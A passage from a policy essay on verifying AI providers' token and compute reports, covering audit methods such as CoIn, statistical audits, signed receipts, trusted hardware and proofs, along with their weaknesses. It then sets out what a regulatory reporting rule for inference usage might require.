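A price can fall because a provider accepts a loss. If a task costs $2 to run and the provider charges 20 cents to attract customers, a report based on prices understates the running cost by a factor of ten.

A low price per token can also hide an inflated token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, by Velasco and colleagues, describes a new competitor that serves the same model at a lower price per token, perhaps below cost, and overreports its tokens. If it halves the price and doubles the count, customers pay the same total but think they are getting a bargain.

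Reporting several quantities limits both tricks. Selling below cost doesn't change the amount of computing, and doubling the token count doesn't change how long the chips take to do the job. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because developers can lower one by raising the other. For example, replacing human-written training data, which takes no computing to produce, with machine-written data saves money but adds a lot of computing.

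### Training expensive reasoning into a cheaper model

A company can also generate long reasoning once and then train a cheaper model on the results, a process called distillation. Suppose a large model uses 100,000 tokens on each of 1 million problems, and a small model learns from the results to solve similar problems in 1,000 tokens each. Tokens per output fall by 99 percent, but the large model's 100 billion tokens don't appear in any customer's record.

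This is also ordinary good engineering. If the small model answers 1 billion requests, the original reasoning adds only 100 tokens per request, so the saving is real. A fall in cost is therefore not a sign of deceit. It would mislead only someone who mistook it for a fall in capability, or who thought the cheap model's price covered the cost of developing the ability.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how a reported training cost can leave out part of the spending behind a model. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoning model that served as its teacher. Reporting the compute behind a model's training data separately would keep such costs visible.

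They would exclude the cost of producing open models that a developer downloads free from others. But they suggest including the cost of open models that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model to remove its cost from the total.

### Auditing hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that checks hidden reasoning without revealing most of it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each block and token into numbers that represent its meaning. It then combines these into a tree of cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if the data change, and gives the auditor the top hash. The auditor picks tokens at random and checks that they match the tree, which makes it hard to bill for tokens that don't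 exist. To detect filler, the audit uses small neural networks to assess whether the tokens belong in their blocks and whether the blocks are relevant to the answer.

The audit caught 94.7 percent of padded responses on average when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but only about 40 percent when 10 percent of the tokens were fake. The test of relevance to the answer also wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning includes steps that lead nowhere. The audit needs the provider's cooperation. It is even less suited to detecting under-reporting, because the tree contains only the tokens the provider puts into it. A provider could leave out half the reasoning and still pass.

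A statistical audit by Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, covers visible text. The auditor needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. From these, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for a piece of text, and compares this with the reported number. A running score combines the evidence from successive outputs:

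new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

The score starts at 1. If the auditor flags a provider only when the score passes 20, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest one stays below 5 percent. With a weight of 0.05, a provider that reports two extra tokens per output raises the score by 10 percent each time, so it passes 20 after 32 outputs. In the researchers' experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 outputs. But it detects only overreporting. If a provider left out two tokens per output, the score would shrink by 10 percent each time and never reach 20.

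An outside estimate could detect reported counts that are too high or too low. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes PALACE, which predicts the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and answer alone. However, it can only predict a typical count. Chen and colleagues found in repeated runs that the amount of reasoning can vary severalfold on the same problem, so a low count for one answer proves little.

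*Token Inflation* (2026) reports ways for a provider to evade all three methods. Under CoIn, a provider could inflate its counts more than fifteenfold without detection. All three methods rely on evidence that the provider controls, so stronger guarantees would require independent evidence of the computation itself.

### Signed receipts for agent jobs

Agent jobs are harder to audit because several companies may handle each call. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system of signed records. The customer first signs an authorisation for the job. The agent software, the broker that routes its calls and the provider that runs the model then sign each handover. For every call, the provider signs a receipt that lists reasoning, output and cached tokens. An auditor matches each accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

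In tests on five open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and had little effect on total throughput. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, which included duplicate receipts, missing receipts and substituted models. A regulator could use the same records to count calls per job, which would make it harder for companies to pass off one job as several.

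The system can't find calls that nobody recorded. In 500 trials, the agent software and the broker hid calls together, and the auditor accepted the result every time. The auditor also accepted all 500 records that the software, the broker and the provider had falsified together. A large AI company that sells its own agent may fill all three roles, so it could mislead the auditor without another company's help.

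### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program. If the token counter ran there, a company couldn't secretly alter it. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also says that only some Nvidia chips offer this protection for AI work, so companies that use other chips, such as Google's, would have to redesign their systems at great cost.

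A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. It keeps the model's parameters secret and doesn't require special chips. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and existing systems can handle only models that use whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern AI chips.

Guo and colleagues reduce the work of verification by checking a small random sample of answers. The provider publishes a hash of its model and attaches a sealed record of intermediate results to every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then reveals its identity and demands proof for the answers. The provider has to repeat the calculation at full precision and prove how far the original results differ from it. A cheaper substitute model produces much larger differences than ordinary rounding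 errors do.

Suppose a company cheats on 10 percent of requests, and each audit of a dishonest answer has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance of catching the company at least once in N audits is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^N

which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 audits. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but because there are so few of them, the system slowed normal service by no more than 1 percent. Guo and colleagues tested it on substituted models and on models run at reduced precision. They argue mathematically that it would also detect inflated token counts, but did not test this separately.

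Random audits are good at finding fraud that affects many customers but poor at finding rare, enormous jobs. If one request in a million belongs to an undeclared research run, 3,000 audits have about a 0.3 percent chance of including one of that run's requests. Because the auditor poses as a customer, it would also never sample a company's internal work.

Proofs and receipts can confirm that reported work took place, but not that the provider did nothing else. If a provider ran 100 attempts and returned the best, it could supply a valid proof for that attempt without mentioning the other 99. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know how much computing the provider did in total.

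### Power, chips and accounts

One way to estimate a company's total compute is to count its chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, each running at a tenth of its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the company reports generating 1 trillion tokens a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, that would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the two-FLOP rule, less than a quarter of the total. The company would have to explain the rest, perhaps as training, prompt processing or research.

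This comparison could reveal only large omissions. If the chips actually ran at a twentieth of their peak speed, the unexplained amount would shrink by about two thirds. Given this uncertainty, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would be too small to detect. OpenAI hasn't said how large its model was, but if it had 100 billion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours would have taken about 7 × 10^21 FLOP a day, less than 1 percent of the example company's total.

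Much of the information for such comparisons already exists. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari reports that cloud providers record chip-hours, chip types, network use and power draw for commercial purposes. Data centres also meter their electricity. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training this way. Classifiers that also use data on network and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested them against a company that disguises its work, and identifying training doesn't show how much compute each customer's task used.

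The chips could provide better evidence. H100s already count the operations they perform, but these counters are for debugging and offer little protection against tampering. According to estimates that Ansari cites, secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that they needn't prevent tampering as long as inspectors can detect it, which is the standard in nuclear inspections.

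Anyone checking the figures could also compare them with the company's financial accounts. A company that earned $100 million at an average of $10 per million tokens must have sold about 10 trillion tokens, so it would have to explain why it reported only 5 trillion. Casper and colleagues point out that costs can be clear and auditable when the amount of computing isn't, so each figure gives some protection against errors or fraud in the other. Discounts and subscriptions would complicate the calculation. Revenue also excludes internal use, although spending on chips and electricity includes it.

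Existing rules don't provide for this kind of verification, even of training compute. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Which checks would stop whom

In the September 2026 survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty mechanisms "currently deployable" because their basic technology is in commercial use. Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of adversary trying to defeat it: developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who modify models, each at three levels of capability. The table gives the results for the mechanisms most relevant to compute reports. The rows don't add up to twelve because some mechanisms don't apply to every adversary.

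| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting for each request | Currently deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Accounting for reasoning and cached tokens | Currently deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Signed tool calls and agent records | Currently deployable | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Trusted hardware | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hardware-backed certificates for each output | Requires research | 0 | 6 | 3 |
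| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires research | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Power and cost monitoring for each inference | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Power and cost monitoring is inadequate against every adversary it applies to. Its "speculative" rating seems fair for individual requests but harsh for averages, since Google has already published the energy used by a median prompt. Ansari thinks the rating could rise to "near-term" within two years if regulators push for it.

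The mechanisms work best against ordinary users with few resources, against whom thirteen of the twenty are adequate. Seventeen are inadequate against a highly capable, state-level organisation that runs the model itself, and the other three (trusted hardware, signed tool calls and limits on the rate of requests) offer only partial protection. The partial rating for trusted hardware also depends on providers building it into their AI services, which none of the four providers in the survey had done.

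Almost all the mechanisms work only if whoever runs the platform cooperates. A regulator could legally compel a private company to cooperate by demanding its billing records, inspecting its data centres and penalising false reports. But a government that runs its own models could control the records, the data centres and the inspectors.

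## What should a reporting rule ask for, and who should see the figures?

A useful rule would require large providers to report how well their systems do on fixed tasks at several token budgets, how many tokens and calls their customers' jobs use, and how large the providers' own biggest jobs are. The test results could be public, while the usage figures would go to a regulator in confidence. Nobody has drafted such a rule, but three proposals from 2026 contain parts of it.

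### Three nearby proposals

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk applications for auditors to inspect on request. The motivating example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1 but took only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

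The logs are the weakest part of the plan as a safety measure, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that this problem is unsolved. It matters less for counting compute, because a log of 50,000 reasoning tokens shows that the model generated that many, whether or not they explain the answer.

Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, recommends performance curves, which can measure compute in tokens, cost or time. Brown also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. These frameworks set out the dangerous abilities that companies test for and how they will respond. To account for high-compute use, a framework has to state an inference budget. For example, somebody can test the claim that a model can't complete an attack with 10 million tokens. If the claim included no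 limit, a failed attempt wouldn't settle it, because the model might succeed with a larger budget.

The position paper by Goemans and colleagues is the broadest of the three. Besides inference gain, it covers "systems gain" from scaffolds and tools, and "asset gain" from restricted resources such as classified data. They call for better measurement of these gains and for forecasts of how far they could raise a model's abilities. They also suggest that testers ask what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time, because a model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. Their suggestion that cloud companies could watch for unusual spikes in inference compute is close to a usage signal, but they are unsure whether dangerous uses would stand out, or continue to do so.

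| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared maximum per call (Caparelli Piochi) | A provider raising the limit on reasoning | Customers making more calls |
| Danger tests at the maximum budget (Caparelli Piochi) | Abilities that appear only with long reasoning | Abilities that need many calls, if the test allows only one |
| Reasoning logs (Caparelli Piochi) | Heavy reasoning in high-risk applications | All other uses |
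| Performance curves (Brown) | A better model, or one that gains more from large budgets | Whether anybody uses those budgets |
| Cloud monitoring (Goemans and colleagues) | A customer whose computing suddenly rises | Heavy use once it has become ordinary |

Most of these measures show what a system could do. Logs and cloud monitoring show how customers use it, but they are meant for inspecting particular applications or customers. Regular figures for tokens and calls per job would show the trend across all applications and customers.

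### Many calls under one limit

A declared maximum limits the tokens in each call but not the number of calls. Suppose a provider allows 32,000 reasoning tokens per call and a customer wants the model to use 3.2 million on a problem. The customer's software can make 100 calls, either in parallel or by passing notes from each call to the next. If the provider halves the limit, the software can make 200 calls.

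In AISI's budget experiments, McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens on their five main benchmarks but let a whole run use millions of tokens, with a total that varied by benchmark. If they had declared the per-call maximum, they would have given the same figure for all five.

Caparelli Piochi recognises that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, and describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model passes its safety tests when run alone at a standard budget. With tools, it repeatedly searches for weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities.

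Caparelli Piochi adds that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. That can be true over a model's lifetime, but a single job of this kind uses far less compute than training. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the same as DeepSeek-V3, so it would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to match its training compute. A job with 500 calls of 32,000 tokens each uses 16 million tokens, so matching training compute would take about 3 million such jobs.

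The declaration is still worth having, because it takes almost no effort to make and evaluators can use it to decide how much reasoning to allow per call. A provider that runs the agent loop itself could also declare the maximum number of calls and tokens it allows for a whole job. If the customer's software runs the loop, only the customer can set that limit.

### Public or confidential figures

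In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a closely related figure for a different purpose, tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. One of their 14 measures is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal inference and customers. They think companies could produce this figure fairly easily, since they already track compute to control costs. But they rate it highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals.

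Industry totals keep each company's figures confidential only if enough companies report. If two companies report and a regulator publishes the total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Totals and averages also make a jump at one company look smaller. If one of five companies has a tenfold rise in tokens per job and the others don't change, the simple average change is only 2.8-fold. The regulator therefore needs each company's figures, even if the public sees only the average.

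Results on fixed tasks are much less sensitive. Customers can run the same tasks and count the tokens themselves, and companies with good results often want to publish them. Researchers outside government could use these results to check the regulator's judgement.

### Models, products and definitions

The simplest solution is for companies to report real use by product and name the models behind each one. Figures reported only by model would miss changes in the scaffold, and figures reported only by product could hide a change of model. Test results should also identify both the model and the scaffold. Casper and colleagues point out that two models may differ only by a little extra training, so regulators may prefer to treat a family of similar models as one. This would also keep a company from restarting its record with every small update.

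The rule also has to specify who reports. Amazon and Google sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and Ansari notes that these platforms add their own logging and filters. A developer's report might leave out those customers, or the developer and the platform might both count them. Making whoever runs the model responsible for the count would avoid both errors, provided the platform passes its totals to the developer.

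Unclear definitions can undermine a reporting duty even when companies know it exists. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this. "Job", "call" and "output" are at least as open to interpretation as "serious incident", so a usage rule would need worked examples of each.

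### How often to report

Quarterly reports would show gradual changes in customers' use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for US rules, would require public risk reports less often. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would be due at least every six months, and developers would have 15 days to report serious security incidents. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so even a 15-day limit would be too slow to warn of a similar job. Companies would need to send a separate notice as soon as an exceptionally large job passed a set size.

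A fixed reporting threshold in dollars would soon be out of date. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, work that just meets a $1 million threshold this year would cost about $14,000 next year. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gave a factor of 32,000, or 27 without the group of results that included the unusually expensive o1. Even the lowest of these rates would make a fixed threshold nearly useless within a year or two.

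Ansari recommends borrowing from the rules against money laundering, in which authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in legislation. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing AI accounting standards every three or six months.

A regulator could also look for relative changes, such as a threefold rise in tokens per job since the last quarter. But a company whose tokens per job rose 2.5-fold every quarter would never reach that threshold, despite a 39-fold rise over a year. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would catch this.

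### Counting internal use

A reporting rule should cover internal use, because a company may use its strongest models for its own research long before customers have access to them. Ord warns that using inference within training could make the most advanced systems less transparent.

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with inference for customers, which helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If a company's internal use doubles from 10 to 20 units while its customers' use doubles from 90 to 180, the internal share stays at 10 percent. If internal use instead rises to 60 while customers use 140, the share triples to 30 percent. The share could also rise because customers left and the company used the idle chips for research, so the regulator should see both amounts, not just the share.

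Companies would have to sort their computing into categories, and a run that produces training data could count as either training or internal inference. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to label both the jobs on a company's chips and the conversations with its internal agents. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that many of their own measures would show a change only after it had happened. A list of the largest internal jobs would be harder to obscure than a percentage, and more useful for finding a sudden change.

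### What a sudden change should trigger

The right response depends on how often the signal is wrong, which nobody knows. Suppose regulators receive 160 product reports a year, two of which coincide with real capability jumps. If the trigger flags one of those two and 10 percent of the other reports, regulators will get about 16 false alarms and one real jump.

When the reported figures change suddenly, the regulator should first ask the company why. The company might explain that it launched an agent product, changed how it counts tokens or won a customer with unusually large jobs. If the explanation suggests new abilities in a dangerous field, the regulator could order an evaluation at the budgets customers now use. Stricter legal duties should depend on the results of that evaluation. A law that imposed them as soon as compute rose would punish companies for inefficiency and encourage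 them to manipulate the count.

Ansari draws a similar lesson from aviation, where investigators are separate from regulators and reporting a problem is separate from legal liability. For compute figures, this would mean penalizing companies for false or missing reports, but not for a rise they report honestly.

Goemans and colleagues describe a more intrusive response for cloud companies. If a customer's compute use spikes and a classifier also detects signs of dangerous content, the company could inspect selected logs, unless the work fits the known business of a verified customer. Requiring both signals should reduce false alarms. But this system would be used to detect misuse by particular customers, and a regulator looking for capability jumps mostly needs totals.

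### An illustrative report

The table shows what a minimal quarterly report might contain. It is only an illustration, and the company and all the numbers are invented.

| Figure | Last quarter | This quarter | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cybersecurity tasks solved with up to 1 million tokens each | 40% | 42% | Everyone |
| The same tasks solved with up to 10 million tokens each | 50% | 65% | Everyone |
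| Mean tokens per job, coding agent | 400,000 | 1.6 million | Regulator |
| Mean calls per job, coding agent | 80 | 200 | Regulator |
| Coding-agent jobs above 10 million tokens | 0.5% | 4% | Regulator |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^11 | 1 × 10^11 | Regulator |
| Internal share of all inference tokens | 12% | 30% | Regulator |
| Largest internal job | 2 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | Regulator |

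Tokens per job quadrupled because the agent made 2.5 times as many calls and used 1.6 times as many tokens in each. Compute per job only doubled, from 8 × 10^16 to 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, because the company switched to a model that needs half as much compute per token.

On the cybersecurity tasks, the new system is hardly better with 1 million tokens, but with 10 million it solves 65 percent, up from 50 percent. The share of customers' jobs that use more than 10 million tokens is now eight times as large. A regulator would have good reason to test the system's cybersecurity abilities at still larger budgets, and to ask about the 90-billion-token job if the company hadn't already sent a notice about it. The public would see the improvement but not how many customers were using budgets that large.

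The report would also need an itemised note on methods showing the calculation behind each total, like the one Casper and colleagues propose for development costs. A company that changes its method should publish one quarter's figures using both the old and new methods, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new method for a trend.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies can fairly object that some of these figures are trade secrets. FLOP per token would reveal roughly how many active parameters a model has. The size of internal jobs could show how seriously a company is pursuing a line of research. Confidential reporting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because regulators' files can leak. Casper and colleagues list this risk among the drawbacks of rigorous accounting. A regulator could ask for wide ranges instead of exact figures, which would still show a tenfold jump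 but reveal much less if they leaked.

Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring individual requests than to collecting totals. Ansari compares the legal position of request monitoring to that of communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. The illustrative report contains no prompts, answers or customer names. Totals can still expose a customer if a category is too narrow, for example if only one laboratory runs very large biology jobs. Statistical agencies merge or withhold small categories to prevent this, and an AI regulator could do the same.

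For small firms, the main burden would be running the fixed tasks, since providers already meter tokens. A system that used its full budget of 10 million tokens on each of 100 tasks would use 1 billion tokens. At $10 per million, that would cost $10,000 per quarter, or $50,000 with five runs of each task. This might be a noticeable expense for a start-up, though hardly for a large developer.

The usual way to spare small firms is to cover only those that train the largest models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute-based rules partly by arguing that only a few companies can do such training, and only once or twice a year. For inference, that exemption would reopen the gap the reports are meant to close, because a small firm can build a powerful agent on another company's model. A threshold based on the number of tokens a firm generates would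 work better, because it would exempt most start-ups and still cover a small firm with very heavy use. However, it would miss a clever scaffold that needs few tokens.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for a reporting rule. Caparelli Piochi would replace the declared budget with a disclosure in the model's documentation. Companies that host open models could report usage like any other provider, and anyone could run the fixed tasks. But people running the models on private machines would report nothing, so a usage rule would cover less of the world's AI use as open models improved.

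A more basic objection is that governments should test what models can do instead. This is right for detecting a better model, and success rates on fixed tasks would have revealed several recent jumps that costs did not show. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that rules based on capability would be more direct, but that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release. Testers also have to choose which tasks to run and how much compute to allow. Usage figures are a poor substitute for testing, but they would help with both choices. They could also reveal heavy work on a problem that no test includes, and give governments a reason to test particular areas more carefully.

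### Independent curves and total compute

Even without a reporting law, independent evaluators could provide many of its benefits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance across a wide range of budgets, state how they ran each test, and compare generations of models at matched budgets. Testing across that range shows what both well-funded users and people with little money could achieve. Evaluators can also test models before release if developers cooperate, as Anthropic did when it gave AISI early versions of Mythos Preview.

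Covering a wide range of token budgets takes a lot of compute. In AISI's study, testing one model on SWE-Bench Pro could take up to 30 billion tokens (100 tasks, 10 runs of each and 30 million tokens per run). Even a shared method can underestimate a model if a different scaffold would bring out more of its ability. No curve shows which budgets customers use, or whether a developer is running thousands of agents on its own research.

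Another option is to report total inference compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a cloud company estimates how much compute each customer used. The total is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job, though it doesn't show what the customer was doing. If a customer used 10^20 FLOP in a month, the regulator can rule out a job of 10^21 FLOP that month without reading any of the customer's data. This also works for customers who rent chips to run open models. A high total is much harder to interpret, because it may come from one large job or a million small ones.

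| Change | Reports per job | Independent curves | Total inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model uses the same tokens | Visible only with success rates | Visible | Not visible |
| Customers switch to long reasoning or agents | Visible | Not visible | Mixed with growth in users |
| A company starts a huge internal job | Visible if internal use counts | Not visible | Visible only if large compared with the total |
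| More people use the same service in the same way | No change | No change | Rises, a false alarm |

A regulator that could manage only one of these should start with the curves, because they measure capability directly and don't depend on companies' own figures. Reports per job would then show which parts of the curves matter in practice. Total compute is most useful as a check on those reports, since the compute used on a company's reported jobs can't exceed its total.
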